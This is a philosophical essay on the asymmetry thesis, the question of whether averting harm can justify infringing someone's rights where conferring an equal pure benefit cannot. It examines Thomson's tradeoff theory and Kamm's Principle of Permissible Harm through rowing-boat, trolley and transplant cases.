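# Why preventing harm may justify infringing rights when conferring benefits does not

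## What is a lesser-evil infringement, and how does averting harm differ from conferring a benefit?

Most philosophers who believe in moral rights do not think that rights are absolute. A right protects its holder against many acts that would make the world better overall. For example, nobody may take a stranger's coat just because someone else would enjoy it more. But when enough is at stake for other people, it can be permissible to infringe a person's right, which means doing something to him that he has a right against. Philosophers call the usual justification for this a *lesser-evil justification*. The name suggests that the infringement is justified because it stops something bad. It is much less clear whether a large enough benefit could also justify infringing a right when nobody is suffering or in danger.

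Suppose a rowing boat is tied up beside a lake and nobody can reach its owner. A passer-by takes the boat without his consent in each of two cases. In the first, a swimmer is drowning, and the passer-by rows out and saves her. In the second, the swimmer is safe and enjoying her day, and the passer-by makes it better by rowing her to an island she has always wanted to see. Suppose also that the owner loses exactly the same in both cases, a scraped hull and an afternoon's fishing, and that the swimmer gains the same amount of welfare, meaning how well things go for her.

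It is hard to believe that an outing could add as much to a life as not drowning, and a reader who doubts it will be comparing a large gain with a small one. A smaller rescue avoids this problem. Suppose the swimmer has a cramp and, without the boat, will get ashore by herself after a wretched, painful hour, while a trip to the island would give her an hour as delightful as that one would be wretched. Taking the boat still seems fine for the rescue and doubtful at best for the outing. The *asymmetry thesis* is the general claim that averting a harm to one person can justify infringing another person's right in circumstances where conferring an equally large benefit could not.

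Judith Jarvis Thomson's *Some Ruminations on Rights* (1977) contains a pair of cases similar to the boat pair. In the first, a child will die without a certain drug, and the only supply within reach is in a locked box on the back porch of someone who is out of town. Thomson thinks one may break open the box and give the child the drug. But one may not take a man's money to buy a color television, even if he has plenty and there is no other way to get the television. Her explanation is that meeting human needs is not a consumer good like any other, though she admits she has no account of what separates needs from mere wants. The pair is weak evidence for the asymmetry, because a child's life also matters far more than a television. That difference in size might fully explain the different verdicts, which is why the boat cases hold size fixed.

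### Claims, and when one may infringe them

A *claim* is a right, held against another person, that they do or not do a certain thing. The boat's owner has a claim against the passer-by that she leave his boat alone. In Thomson's usage, to *infringe* a claim is to fail to act as it requires, and to *violate* a claim is to infringe it wrongly. Someone who breaks into the box to save the child infringes the owner's claims but, if Thomson is right, violates none of them.

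Some people resist that middle category. They may say that breaking the box is wrong but excusable. Thomson answers that an excuse requires something like rage, ignorance or panic, and that the people on the porch may be acting calmly after weighing everything. Or they may say that the owner never had a claim that covered this situation, only a narrower one with an exception for dying children. Thomson answers that the rescuers must afterwards offer to pay at least part of the cost of the box and the drug, and asks why they should have to if the owner had no right in the matter. This reply is weaker than it looks, because later in the same article Thomson explains the payment as a fair sharing of the burden of helping the child, and fairness might require that much whether or not anyone had infringed a right. Still, the idea that we can owe something to a person we were permitted to act against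 is familiar, and the term "infringement" captures it.

Claims differ in *stringency*, or strength. Thomson holds that one may break the box to save the child but may not kill the box's owner to do so, because a claim not to be killed is far more stringent than any claim over a box. She also suggests that a claim is more stringent the more its holder cares. One may snap a man's toothpick to save a life even if he refuses out of stubbornness, but she thinks one would have to leave the box and the drug alone if their owner valued them immensely, and for no disreputable reason. A claim against being pinched is weak enough that, in her view, one may pinch a person to spare a single cow some suffering, even if that suffering is considerably less than excruciating.

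Each claim therefore has a *threshold*, the amount at stake above which infringing it becomes permissible, and more stringent claims have higher thresholds. (Thomson's later tradeoff principle is an attempt to say where the thresholds lie.) On the standard view, as stated in *Lesser-evil justifications* (Gordon-Solmon and Pummer 2022), one has a lesser-evil justification when the harm one can prevent is great enough compared with the stringency of the rights one would infringe. This formula mentions only the prevention of harm. If it were a definition, there could be no lesser-evil justification for the island outing, but only because of what the term means. One could still ask whether there is also a "greater-good" justification, and the asymmetry thesis is an answer to that question.

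### Consent and liability

Harming someone is easier to justify if they have consented, as a patient who agrees to surgery waives a claim against being cut. A person can also lose a claim through his own conduct, and philosophers then call him *liable* to the harm. McMahan, in *Necessity and Proportionality in Morality and Law*, gives the example of a woman standing on a bridge over a runaway trolley. Toppling her onto the track would stop the trolley and save five people, but most people think it would be wrong. They change their minds on learning that she maliciously set the trolley going and went to the bridge to watch the five die. A lesser-evil justification is needed when neither of these justifications is available, because the person harmed has not agreed to the harm or done anything to forfeit their claim against it.

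Rodin (2011), in *Justifying Harm*, compares harming someone who is liable to be harmed with harming someone as the lesser evil. In one case, a man kills a villain because nothing else will save the villain's innocent victim. In the other, a man rushing to catch an infant teetering at the edge of a precipice knocks over a bystander and bruises his ribs. Both act permissibly, but only the bystander can complain that his rights were infringed, and only he is owed an apology or compensation. Effects on third parties also matter differently. The villain is no less liable to defensive killing if he is a surgeon on whom five other lives depend, but if the bystander is a surgeon and the bruises will keep him from operating, that counts against knocking him down. Because a lesser-evil justification depends on the consequences for everyone, it requires an account of which consequences count. Rodin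 speaks freely of "benefits" to third parties that can offset harm, but his examples are mostly lives saved, so they don't support borrowing someone's boat without permission for a pleasure trip.

McMahan addresses the point in passing. On the ordinary view he describes, the harm one prevents must be substantially greater than the harm one inflicts on an innocent person, and how much greater depends on several factors, including whether the good effect is preventing a harm or conferring a benefit. For example, it might be acceptable to harm someone as a side effect of sparing that same person a slightly greater harm, yet unacceptable to inflict the same harm as a means of giving somebody else a vastly greater benefit. That seems right, but the two cases differ in three ways: who gains, whether the harm is a means or a side effect, and whether the gain is an averted harm. The example therefore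 doesn't isolate the asymmetry, though it shows that McMahan, who has thought hard about proportionality, takes it for granted.

### The trolley and the transplant

Two stock cases recur throughout this literature, and both originated with the philosopher Philippa Foot. In the standard version of the first, from Thomson's (1985) *The Trolley Problem*, a runaway trolley is heading for five track workmen. A bystander can throw a switch to turn it onto a spur, where it will kill one workman instead. Thomson thinks the bystander may throw the switch.

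In the transplant case, a surgeon has five patients who will die today without new organs. Two need a lung, two need a kidney and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type has come in for a check-up. The surgeon asks him to donate his organs, and he declines. Everyone Thomson asked about the case said that the surgeon may not cut him up despite his refusal.

Both acts would save a net four lives, so the amount of harm averted cannot be all that matters. One explanation is that the surgeon needs the young man's body, while the bystander could save the five even if the lone workman weren't there. Thomson thinks this is too simple, because she judges that the bystander may turn the trolley even when the spur loops back toward the five and only the one man's body stops it. The trolley and transplant cases cannot test the asymmetry thesis, because everyone who gains in them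 gains by not dying. But they show that a fair test must hold constant how a person or their property is used. The boat cases do this, since the passer-by uses the owner's property in the same way for the rescue and for the outing.

### Worse than what?

So far "harm" and "benefit" have been doing their work without definitions, and the definitions matter a good deal. To call an outcome a harm is usually to compare it with something, a *baseline*. On the counterfactual view, people suffer harm when something leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. On the temporal view, which Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, discusses under the name "historical", they suffer harm when they become worse off than they were before. The non-comparative view drops the comparison between one state of a person and another, and says that people suffer harm when they are in a bad condition, however they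 got there. (Seana Shiffrin's account, on which harm is a condition sharply at odds with the person's own will, belongs to this last family.)

In a case from *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh 2022), different baselines for harm lead to different verdicts. A professor with a very high IQ takes a drug that lowers it by a few points. She is worse off than before and worse off than she would have been, so on both comparative views she has suffered a harm. But she is still very clever and not badly off, so on the non-comparative view she has only lost a benefit. Unruh thinks this second verdict stretches ordinary usage too far. Shiffrin accepts the parallel verdict about a billionaire who accidentally loses a thousand dollars, but Rabenberg finds it strange.

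The counterfactual view also faces an awkward case. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. Robin is worse off than he would have been with the clubs, so the view implies that he was harmed, though he seems only to have missed out on a present. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, argue that the verdict should depend on what one takes as the default. If Robin has caddied for Batman for years and has received new clubs at the start of every season, going without them this year looks more like a harm.

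Unruh's proposal combines two baselines. Someone suffers harm if she is badly off, or if she was well off and is now worse off. This definition requires a neutral level of welfare, at which things are going neither well nor badly for a person. This level also makes it possible to state the asymmetry thesis with some precision.

### Three gains of the same size

On a scale where 0 is the neutral level, negative numbers represent lives that are going badly and positive numbers represent lives that are going well. Three kinds of help could each leave someone 100 points better off than she would be without it. *Relief* ends suffering by raising a person from −100 to 0. *Protection* prevents a fall from a good condition by keeping a person at +150 when she would otherwise drop to +50. *Enrichment* improves a condition that is already good, raising a person from +50 to +150. Enrichment is what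 Shiffrin calls a *pure benefit*, a good that does not consist in removing or preventing a harm.

The numbers are illustrative. Nobody can measure them in a real person, and the scale assumes that a point below zero is worth the same as a point above it, which a critic might well dispute. The scale is useful for showing how the baselines sort the cases. The table gives each recipient's position if nobody helps, assuming that the person at −100 has always been there.

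| Gain | If nobody helps | Worse off than with help? | Worse off than before? | In a bad condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief | stays at −100 | yes | no | yes |
| Protection | falls from +150 to +50 | yes | yes | no |
| Enrichment | stays at +50 | yes | no | no |

The counterfactual column has "yes" in every row. Someone who uses that baseline, and who counts a refusal to help as something that can leave a person worse off, cannot even state the asymmetry thesis, because every withheld benefit becomes a harm. On the temporal view alone, by contrast, too little counts as harm, since a life that has been painful from birth would contain none. On Unruh's combined view, relief and protection both deal with harms, but enrichment does not. On the non-comparative view, only relief does, so protection is grouped with enrichment.

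Protection is the useful case because it involves averting a harm without ending or preventing suffering, whereas saving the drowning swimmer does both. In both protection and enrichment, the recipient ends up at +150 with help and at +50 without it. The only difference is where she started. Someone who thinks that protection can justify taking the boat but enrichment cannot must believe that a loss matters in a way that an equal missed gain does not, even when nobody will be badly off either way. Someone who treats protection and enrichment alike, and sets only relief apart, is concerned with suffering rather than with averting harm as such.

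### A strong thesis and a weak one

The asymmetry thesis has two versions. On the *strong thesis*, pure benefits to others, however large, never justify infringing a claim. On the *weak thesis*, they can, but they justify less than averted harms of the same size.

For a given claim, let the threshold H be the number of points of averted harm needed to make infringing it permissible, and let the threshold B be the number of points of pure benefit needed. If there is no asymmetry, B equals H. On the weak thesis, B is larger than H but finite, and on the strong thesis, no finite B exists. Suppose that H for the owner's claim to his boat is 60. Averting 100 points of harm then makes taking the boat permissible. Conferring 100 points of benefit also does if B is 90, but not if B is 300, and the weak thesis is compatible with either value. So we cannot use the boat cases to decide between the two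 theses, because taking the boat for a benefit of a particular size is impermissible on the strong thesis and also on the weak thesis if B is high enough.

Something like the strong thesis seems to hold in the ethics of war. In *Proportionality and Necessity* (2008), Thomas Hurka observes that some goods seem unable to count in favor of a war at all, such as the pleasure of bored soldiers eager for combat, the profound art a war might inspire, or even the end of a recession. Yet the pain of soldiers who do not want to fight, the loss of great art and damage to the economy all seem to count fully against a war. This lends some support to the idea that what a good justifies can depend on its type as well as its amount.

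Hurka's distinction differs from the one in the asymmetry thesis, though, because he contrasts the good a war does with the harm it does, while the thesis contrasts two kinds of good. Besides, ending a recession relieves people who are out of work, so one of the goods that Hurka excludes looks more like relief than enrichment. His longer treatment, *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, makes the mismatch plainer. It considers a war that would prevent a recession, which is a case of protection. Preventing the recession helps to justify the war if an aggressor would cause it by seizing oil fields, but not if another country would cause it by lawfully shutting off its own oil exports. On this view, what matters in war is whether the harm results from a wrong, but a drowning swimmer need not be the victim of any wrong.

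Digital minds, meaning minds that run on computer hardware and have welfare, make the choice between the two theses urgent. There could be enormous numbers of them, and some might be super-beneficiaries, which gain far more welfare from a given resource than any human does. If the weak thesis is true, the gains from making such minds happier could in principle exceed any finite threshold, and it might then be permissible to infringe human claims to benefit minds that were already content.

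## Does Thomson's theory of rights treat averted harm and added good differently?

Choosing between the strong thesis and the weak one requires some account of what sets a claim's threshold. In *The Realm of Rights*, Thomson (1990) gives a much more systematic account than the one in her article about the child and the locked box. It rests on what she calls the *Tradeoff Idea*. In its first version, infringing a claim is permissible if and only if it would do "sufficiently much more good" than respecting the claim would. This does not imply that anyone must infringe a claim when the balance is favorable. A slightly better outcome is also not enough to justify infringement, although it would be for a utilitarian who thinks that one ought always to produce the most good.

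Thomson counts only how good or bad an act's results would really be for the people affected, whatever those people feel or believe about the results. She leaves out the value of acts themselves. Some philosophers would include it, treating a murder as a worse event than a death from disease and weighing the murders an act prevents against the murder it involves. Thomson compares two communities, one starving because of a natural famine and the other because of villains who want to eliminate it, and holds that food is equally good for the people in both.

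Thomson also considers whose good should be compared. Comparing everyone who would gain from the infringement with everyone who would gain from restraint gives no special attention to the claim holder. Her revised version therefore counts only what the claim holder would gain from restraint. Infringing a claim is permissible if and only if doing so would be sufficiently much better for the people it helps than respecting the claim would be for the person who holds it.

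### What makes a claim stringent

Thomson thinks that no single amount of good counts as "sufficiently much" for every claim. She thinks one may kick a man in the shin, causing him brief, mild pain and a bruise, if doing so would somehow save four lives. In the transplant case the surgeon would also save four lives on balance, but he may not proceed. The gain is the same, so the difference must lie in the claims. The young man's claim against being cut up is far more stringent than anyone's claim against a bruise.

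According to Thomson's *Aggravation Principle*, a claim is more stringent the worse its infringement would make things for its holder. Her *Comparison Principle* applies this across people: one person's claim is more stringent than another's if and only if infringing it would make things worse for its holder than infringing the other claim would for the other person. A claim's source therefore doesn't affect its stringency. A claim that comes from a promise is exactly as stringent as one that comes from ownership if infringing either would be equally bad for its holder.

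Suppose a second man has a rare disease that makes a kick in the shin fatal. Under the Aggravation Principle, Thomson thinks his claim against being kicked is itself strong, rather than a weak claim like everyone else's alongside a separate, strong claim against being killed. Cutting off someone's legs is a much graver wrong than shaving off his beard because it cripples him, so what one does to a person by means of an act can make the act itself graver. She adds that anyone with a claim against an end also has a claim, at least as strong, against any means to that end. For example, nobody ordinarily has a claim that Thomson not press her own doorbell, but if pressing it would electrocute a man wired to the circuit, he has a very stringent claim that she not press it.

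In the boat case, this means that the worse the owner's loss, the stronger his claim. If he ends up with a scraped hull and misses an afternoon's fishing, his claim is fairly weak. If the boat is his only way to reach a hospital, his claim is very strong, even though the passer-by does the same thing in both cases.

Thomson says the Tradeoff Idea is still "grossly oversimple". A driver whose brakes have failed, and who must hit either Lewis or Michael, may toss a coin and kill the loser, although no extra good comes of it. A harmless-looking kick that would save five people may be impermissible because it would also jostle a bystander off a cliff. No gain, however large, justifies infringing a claim if the same gain is possible without infringing any claim. Thomson imagines these complications away, so that only the claim and the gain remain. The boat cases also lack them, since nobody else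 is involved and there is no other boat.

### Missing a good counts as something bad

Thomson's explanation of her terms implies that it does not matter whether a gain is an averted harm or an added good. She counts the absence of a good thing that someone could have received as something bad happening to that person, and the absence of a bad thing that could have happened to them as something good. If a stranger stops a piano from falling on her head, for example, the piano's not falling is a good thing that happens to her. She compares this to opportunity cost in economics, where giving up a gain counts as a cost.

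Thomson's theory assumes that missing a good is as bad for someone as getting it would have been good. She relies on this symmetry when she states the Tradeoff Idea once in terms of what would be better for people and once in terms of what would be worse for them, and offers the two as alternatives.

On Thomson's theory, relief, protection and enrichment, the three gains of 100 points from the previous section, therefore count equally. So do sparing one swimmer her painful hour and giving the other her trip to the island. In effect, Thomson measures gains against the counterfactual baseline, on which a person is worse off whenever a benefit is withheld from them.

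This is not an argument against the asymmetry thesis. Thomson introduces the usage while arguing that it makes no difference whether villains or nature caused someone's need, and she never considers whether a missed treat should weigh as much as an injury. She also leaves "good for a person" to intuition instead of analyzing it. Someone could therefore insist that getting out of misery is a bigger good than the numbers reflect. But they would be disputing the size of the gain, and the asymmetry thesis is about gains of the same size.

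A defender of the thesis could instead accept Thomson's vocabulary and add that missed treats, though bad in her sense, do less to justify an infringement. But this would revise her theory. At the end of her chapter on tradeoffs, she holds that, complications aside, the size of the gain required and the way it must be distributed both depend "entirely" on the stringency of the claim, which in turn depends on how bad the infringement would be for the claim holder. For a claim of a given stringency, the threshold is therefore the same whether the gain is averted harm or pure benefit, and the recipient's starting point does not affect it.

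### Many small gains and one large one

The other requirement, that the gain be properly distributed, may seem a more likely source of the asymmetry. Suppose that kicking a man would cause him a little pain and produce a very large total of good, made up of tiny gains, "small satisfactions, perhaps", spread over a great many people. Thomson thinks one may not kick him. She proposes that an infringement is permissible only if at least one person's gain would be large enough to justify it alone. She calls this proposal the *High-Threshold Thesis* and writes that "where claims are concerned, the numbers do not count".

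Let *g*₁, *g*₂, … *g*ₙ be the gains to the *n* people whom an infringement would help, and let T be the threshold for the claim. If gains simply added up, the infringement would be permissible when

*g*₁ + *g*₂ + … + *g*ₙ ≥ T.

On the High-Threshold Thesis, the condition is instead that

max(*g*₁, *g*₂, … *g*ₙ) ≥ T.

Suppose T is 60 for the claim against the kick. If the kick would give ten million people a small satisfaction worth 0.001 points each, the total gain is 10,000 points, but the kick is impermissible because no one person gains more than 0.001. If the kick would instead save one person's life, worth 1,000 points to her, it is permissible, even though the total gain is only a tenth as large.

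Thomson's constraint excludes appeals to many small averted harms as well as many small pleasures. Thomson holds that one may not cause a person pain to spare billions of others a comparable pain, and that on any view it is wrong to kill a person to save billions from a minor headache. The constraint does not rule out infringing a right to give one person an enormous pure benefit. If the kick would raise a single contented person from +50 to +1,050, the largest gain is 1,000 points, as in the rescue, so the condition is met just as easily. The thesis would therefore defeat any argument that relies on many digital minds each gaining a little, but not an argument that relies on one super-beneficiary.

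Thomson also thinks a probable gain can justify infringing a right. If kicking a man will very probably save someone's life, she thinks the kick is permissible even if that person dies anyway. She calls what the kicker provides an *advantage*, and measures it by multiplying the increase in probability by the size of the good. Raising someone's chance of a 100-point gain from zero to 80 percent is an advantage of 80 points, which exceeds a threshold of 60. The calculation is the same whether the good is a rescue or an outing.

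Her verdicts on particular cases, collected from several chapters, give a better sense of where she thinks the thresholds lie.

| What the claim holder suffers | What others gain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Brief, mild pain and a bruise | Four people do not die | Permissible |
| A little pain | Small satisfactions for a great many people | Impermissible |
| Pain | Billions avoid a comparable pain | Impermissible |
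| A very minor burn | Five people do not die | Permissible |
| A burn that permanently disables | Five people do not die | Impermissible |
| Ten years of nausea | One person does not die | Impermissible |
| Blindness, or the loss of both legs | Any number of people do not die | Impermissible |
| Death | Billions avoid a minor headache | Impermissible |

In every case in the table where the infringement is permissible, someone escapes death, and the only pure benefits are tiny. The table has no case in which one person who is already doing well gains something as large as a life. Without such a case, the eight verdicts fit the asymmetry thesis and its denial equally well. Readers who agree with all eight may have no settled view about large benefits.

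### The objection from very large numbers

The High-Threshold Thesis is hard to accept for weak claims. Mooney (1992), reviewing *The Realm of Rights*, allows that it may be wrong to kill one person even to save a million. But he thinks it perfectly acceptable for someone to tweak his nose to prevent a million other nose-tweakings. Thomson's thesis implies that this is unacceptable, because no single person would gain more than Mooney would lose.

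Thomson expects people to "feel nervous" as the numbers climb, and she attributes this to the thought that if billions could be spared a pain, the claim holder ought to volunteer to suffer it. Perhaps he ought to, she replies, though it is then unclear why he shouldn't also volunteer for five people, or two, or one. But she is asking what others may do if he refuses. She thinks that people who never give blood ought to, but that nobody may take it from them by force.

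The point about blood is good, but it answers only those whose confidence about large numbers comes from a duty to volunteer. Mooney can say that the million tweaked noses justify tweaking his whether or not he has such a duty. The reply also fits poorly with Thomson's 1977 article, where she justified snapping the stubborn man's toothpick to save a life on the ground that it would be indecent of him to refuse. If that indecency mattered then, it is odd that a duty to volunteer should make no difference in 1990. She could answer that saving the life justified snapping the toothpick, and that the indecency was only a sign of this. That is probably the better reading, but it gives up the reason she offered.

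Thomson accepts the High-Threshold Thesis but rests no later argument on it, and asks only that those who reject it find some other way to rule out killing one person to cure a great many headaches. One option is to let gains add up as long as each is comparable to what the claim holder would lose. Sparing a million people a tweaked nose would then outweigh tweaking one person's nose, but curing headaches, however many, would not outweigh a death. Under this looser constraint, many people's gains could together justify an infringement that no single gain could justify. But it too would sort gains by size, so a thousand people who each gain 50 points would have the same standing whether they were escaping misery or adding to their happiness.

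### Claims that no gain overrides

Some claims have no finite threshold at all. Thomson calls a claim *maximally stringent* if no gain from infringing it, however large, would make that permissible. She reaches this category in two steps. It seems plain to her that no possible gain to one other person could justify killing someone, and if numbers do not count, then gains to any number of others cannot justify it either, whatever horrors they would escape. She thinks the same of blinding people and cutting off their legs. (She treats the trolley case as an exception because, before anyone knew who would be working where, turning the trolley was to the advantage of all the workmen.)

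Many other claims are not maximally stringent. For example, saving one life overrides a claim against being caused pain. Maximally stringent claims can also differ in stringency. Being tortured to death is worse than simply dying, so the Comparison Principle makes the claim against being tortured to death more stringent than the claim against being killed, though on Thomson's view nothing overrides either claim.

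The first step is a stronger claim than it may seem. The judgment that no possible gain would be enough covers cases far outside ordinary experience, and Thomson supports it only by saying that she finds it plain. Someone who agrees that one may not kill one person to save a second from death might hesitate if the second person faced a thousand years of torture.

If Thomson is right, part of the strong thesis is true, because no pure benefit, however large, could justify killing, blinding or maiming anyone. But this does not support the asymmetry, since no averted harm could justify these things either. Harms and benefits can differ only where averting some harm would justify infringing a claim, so we have to look at weaker claims, such as those over boats and money or the claim not to have one's shins bruised.

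### Where an asymmetry could still enter

Thomson argues that nobody has a natural claim to be saved, so she can't distinguish the two cases by saying that the drowning swimmer has a claim to help and the contented swimmer doesn't. If that were the difference, taking the boat for the drowning swimmer would mean choosing between two people's claims, while taking it for the contented swimmer would be a plain infringement.

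Thomson again uses the transplant case. Suppose that Alfred, who will die without a new heart, has a claim that the surgeon save him. Being refused would be as bad for Alfred as being killed would be for the young man, so by the Comparison Principle their claims are equally stringent, and the surgeon could toss a coin to decide between them, which he clearly may not do. The supposition has an even less plausible implication for Bert, who will die without a new kidney. The young man would get by with one kidney, so Bert's claim would be stronger than his, and the surgeon could take the kidney by force. Thomson concludes that neither patient has a claim that the surgeon save him.

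The argument depends on measuring claims to be saved and claims against being cut open on the same scale. Someone could reply that claims to aid exist but are weaker, even when as much is at stake for the claimholder. Rumbold (2018), in *Towards a More Particularist View of Rights' Stringency*, challenges a related generalization, that rights by their nature tend to override competing considerations. If stringency varies with the kind of claim, a weak claim to be saved might be enough to justify infringing a boat owner's right but not a man's right to his kidney. This would produce an asymmetry between rescue and enrichment, but only by giving up the Comparison Principle.

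Elsewhere in her book, Thomson does distinguish harming people from failing to benefit them. She holds that we have a claim against others not to be harmed, and that one person harms another only if he makes the other's condition worse than it was before. She rejects the counterfactual test because of cases such as a man shooting someone whom a second attacker would otherwise have stabbed to death. The shooter plainly harms his victim, even though the victim would have been no better off without him. By Thomson's test, Batman does not harm Robin by keeping the golf clubs, and he infringes no claim of Robin's unless he has promised him the clubs. But this distinction separates acts that need a justification from acts that do not. It applies to what one may do to the boat's owner, and does not settle which gains to a swimmer could justify doing it.

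Thomson also amends the Aggravation Principle so that *belief-mediated* distress does not make a claim more stringent. This is distress a person feels because of something she believes, such as grief or embarrassment, but not pain or nausea. Thomson makes the change because a woman who would be devastated to lose her grandmother's last teacup has no stronger a claim to it than one who has steeled herself against grief. A defender of the asymmetry might similarly exclude or discount a type of good for the people who would gain from infringing a claim. But Thomson's distinction does not separate harms from benefits. Grief and satisfaction at a job well done are both belief-mediated, while nausea and the coziness of a warm bath are not.

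Thomson's 1977 article is more promising because in it she treated the type of good as important. Her later theory has trouble explaining her verdict that one may not take a rich man's money to buy a color television. The man would hardly notice the loss, so his claim is weak, and the buyer might enjoy the television for years. The theory could perhaps explain the verdict if even the weakest claim had a threshold higher than a television's value to anyone, but Thomson also allowed a pinch that spares a cow some suffering, and it is hard to believe that this always does more good than years of enjoying a television. In 1977 she explained the verdict by distinguishing needs from wants, and the later Tradeoff Idea has no such distinction.

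In another case in the article, a gain smaller than a life seems to help justify an infringement. In a state of eleven people, one will die without a drug. Eight of the others are willing to supply it, though this would leave them with barely enough for themselves, and the remaining two have plenty but refuse to give any. Since the eight can save the patient themselves, taking the drug from the two would only spare the eight a steep fall in their resources, which resembles protection more than relief. Thomson feels that it would be unfair to leave the whole burden to the eight, though she admits that she does not see clearly how they can presume to take from the others. She explains that the burden of meeting a need should be shared, and nobody needs to go to the island. She ends by saying that every redistribution she has defended is meant to meet human needs, and that taxing people simply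 to reduce inequality is "a wholly different matter".

Need also matters in the later book, but outside the theory of claims. Thomson thinks it would be monstrous not to throw a life preserver to a drowning child, but she asks why the child must have a claim for this to be so. Dire need that is easy to meet might be enough to make the refusal gravely wrong. She also insists that claims are not the only things that bear on what a person may do. Someone who wants to keep her symmetrical balance could therefore locate the asymmetry in need, since it isn't monstrous not to offer a happy swimmer a boat trip. But the life preserver belongs to the person who throws it, and a duty to use one's own things to save a child does not by itself include permission to use someone else's.

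## Which good effects can justify harming an innocent person, according to Kamm and her critics?

In Thomson's theory, what a gain can justify depends on its size and distribution. The moral philosopher Frances Kamm thinks it also depends on how the gain and the harm come about. If she is right, some goods may be unable to justify harming a person no matter how large they are, and pure benefits might be among them.

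### Harm that follows from a good

The *doctrine of double effect* is a familiar explanation of the trolley and transplant verdicts. It holds that intending a harm is wrong even as a means to a greater good, but a greater good can outweigh a harm one merely foresees. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, rejects this explanation partly because of another of Foot's cases. A doctor can save five patients with a gas that will also kill a bystander who cannot leave. The doctor doesn't want the bystander to die, and the death doesn't help the patients, but releasing the gas still seems wrong. Kamm thinks it would be equally wrong to save the five people on the track by ramming the runaway trolley with a second trolley that will run someone over on the way.

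To examine why one may turn the first trolley, Kamm uses a case in which the five are sitting on a giant turntable. Nobody can divert the trolley, but a bystander can rotate the turntable to move the five out of its path. Once they reach safety, their weight sets off a rockslide that kills someone else. Kamm thinks the bystander may rotate the turntable, because the harm occurs after the five are out of danger and results from their new position.

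Turning the trolley is very similar. The trolley's moving away from the five and their being free of the threat are the same event under two descriptions, so the first does not *cause* the second. Kamm calls their safety the "noncausal flip side" of the trolley's moving away. The second trolley, by contrast, has to push the first one aside before anyone is safe, and it kills someone in the process. Kamm calls it a *mere means*, something that produces a good without being part of it.

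Kamm's *Principle of Permissible Harm*, in the version she gives in these lectures, concerns acts that seriously harm innocent people who threaten nobody. Such an act is permissible if the lesser harm results from the greater good, from a component of that good, or from a means that has one of these as its flip side. It is impermissible if a mere means to the good directly causes the harm, or if the harm is itself a mere means, as when someone topples a man off a bridge so that his body stops the trolley. The word "directly" matters because Kamm would let a doctor save five people with a harmless gas even if it changed the air currents, which then carried deadly germs to someone else. The principle includes the word "component" because the five's first safe moment is only the start of the good that justifies the act. Kamm says nobody should turn the trolley and kill a man if the five would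 live for just one more instant.

Kamm does not think this version is quite right. Suppose a deadly tractor is also heading for the five, and the trolley, as it turns away, will press a switch that stops the tractor. Turning the trolley still seems permissible, but its departure alone does not make the five safe, so their survival is not its flip side. Kamm suspects that the underlying idea is simpler. In the permissible cases, one person replaces others as the victim, whereas in the impermissible ones the agent subordinates him to them, either by using him or by treating his life as less important than using some device that would help them. Kamm reports in *Responses to Commentators on Intricate Ethics* (2008) that one critic found her main ideas "Kammouflaged" by such fine causal distinctions.

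### Does "greater good" include making people happier?

Kamm builds the principle from cases in which people will otherwise die. She adds that the same problem can arise when only significant harm is at stake, but she does not say whether it can arise when only benefits are. *Frances Kamm*, an interview with her (Voorhoeve 2009), contains a rough version of the principle that is also unclear on this point. It first allows harm to some people when this is necessary to save a greater number of others. It then says that one may do "greater good for some" although lesser harm to others may come of it, which, taken literally, covers any good.

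A variation on the turntable case shows that what the principle permits depends on the meaning of "greater good". Suppose the five people on the turntable are content and in no danger. Turning it would carry them to a place where each would gain years of extra happiness, but their arrival would dislodge a rock that would break a stranger's leg. As in the rescue case, the harm follows from the good. If "greater good" just means a larger quantity of good, the principle permits turning the table. Many people who would accept a broken leg to save five lives will object to this, and if they are right, "greater good" must have a narrower meaning that the causal part of the principle does not supply.

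Kamm limits which greater goods can justify harming an innocent person. She imagines five people who depend on life support that someone provides without having a duty to. He can turn a trolley so that it cuts off this support, or so that it kills another person, who receives nothing from him. Saving the five would be the greater good, but Kamm thinks he should let the trolley end his aid. The five have no right to his continued aid, so they would have no complaint if it ended, whereas the other person would have a complaint if killed. She concludes that "not just any greater good will override the complaint" of the person in the trolley's new path. The good has to be one whose absence would give somebody a complaint.

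This is the closest Kamm comes in the lectures to saying which goods count. She uses "complaint" to cover more than accusations of injustice, since she thinks the five could have one even if a strong wind were driving the trolley at them. In this broad sense, the drowning swimmer would presumably have a complaint if nobody came, and the contented swimmer would have none about missing her trip to the island, though Kamm does not draw that conclusion. If she did, her view would resemble the asymmetry thesis but not fully match it, because in her life-support case even five deaths give rise to no complaint. It is also unclear what she would say about protecting someone who would otherwise fall, by sheer bad luck, from a very good condition to a fairly good one.

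The boat cases fall outside the principle because it concerns serious harm. If it did apply to them, it would absurdly forbid scraping a hull to save a life, since the boat is a mere means to the rescue.

### Inviolability

If rights matter so much, it can seem odd that nobody may violate one person's right in order to prevent five equally bad violations of the same right. Philosophers call this the paradox of deontology. A common answer is that each of us is especially responsible for what we do ourselves. Kamm tells Voorhoeve that this did not satisfy her because, if she had set a bomb that would kill five people and could now stop it only by killing a sixth, she would still not be permitted to kill him, even though doing so would leave her responsible for one killing instead of five.

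Kamm's own answer appeals to the victims' worth, which is measured partly by what it is permissible to do to them. If it were permissible to kill one person to prevent five murders, everyone, including the five, would be someone others may use in that way. If it is impermissible, everyone is to that extent *inviolable*, including the five, even if someone murders them. Kamm suspects that people have this status because they are rational beings, but she doesn't claim to have shown it.

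Shelly Kagan, a consequentialist critic, objects that making people more inviolable also makes them less *saveable*, since others may do less to rescue them. Being worth saving also seems to be a mark of high status. Kamm replies that Kagan is measuring the value of groups. Even if we might kill one person to save a thousand, this would show little about how much any one of the thousand matters, just as someone might sacrifice a precious jug for a big enough pile of knick-knacks. She suggests that a better test is how large a loss, short of death, one would impose on somebody else to save a single drowning person.

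Inviolability alone gives no reason to favor preventing harms over conferring benefits. A person becomes less inviolable with each purpose for which others may harm him, whether that purpose is rescue or entertainment. But one could argue for the asymmetry by combining Kamm's test with Kagan's objection. Everyone loses the same protection whether we let people take others' boats for rescues or for outings. Allowing it for rescues also makes everyone easier to save, which bears on how much a person matters, as protection does. Allowing it for outings instead makes everyone easier to please, and being someone for whose pleasure others must bear losses looks more like the status of a pampered aristocrat than the dignity of a person. Neither Kamm nor Kagan makes this argument, and it is weaker for benefits that would transform a life than for outings.

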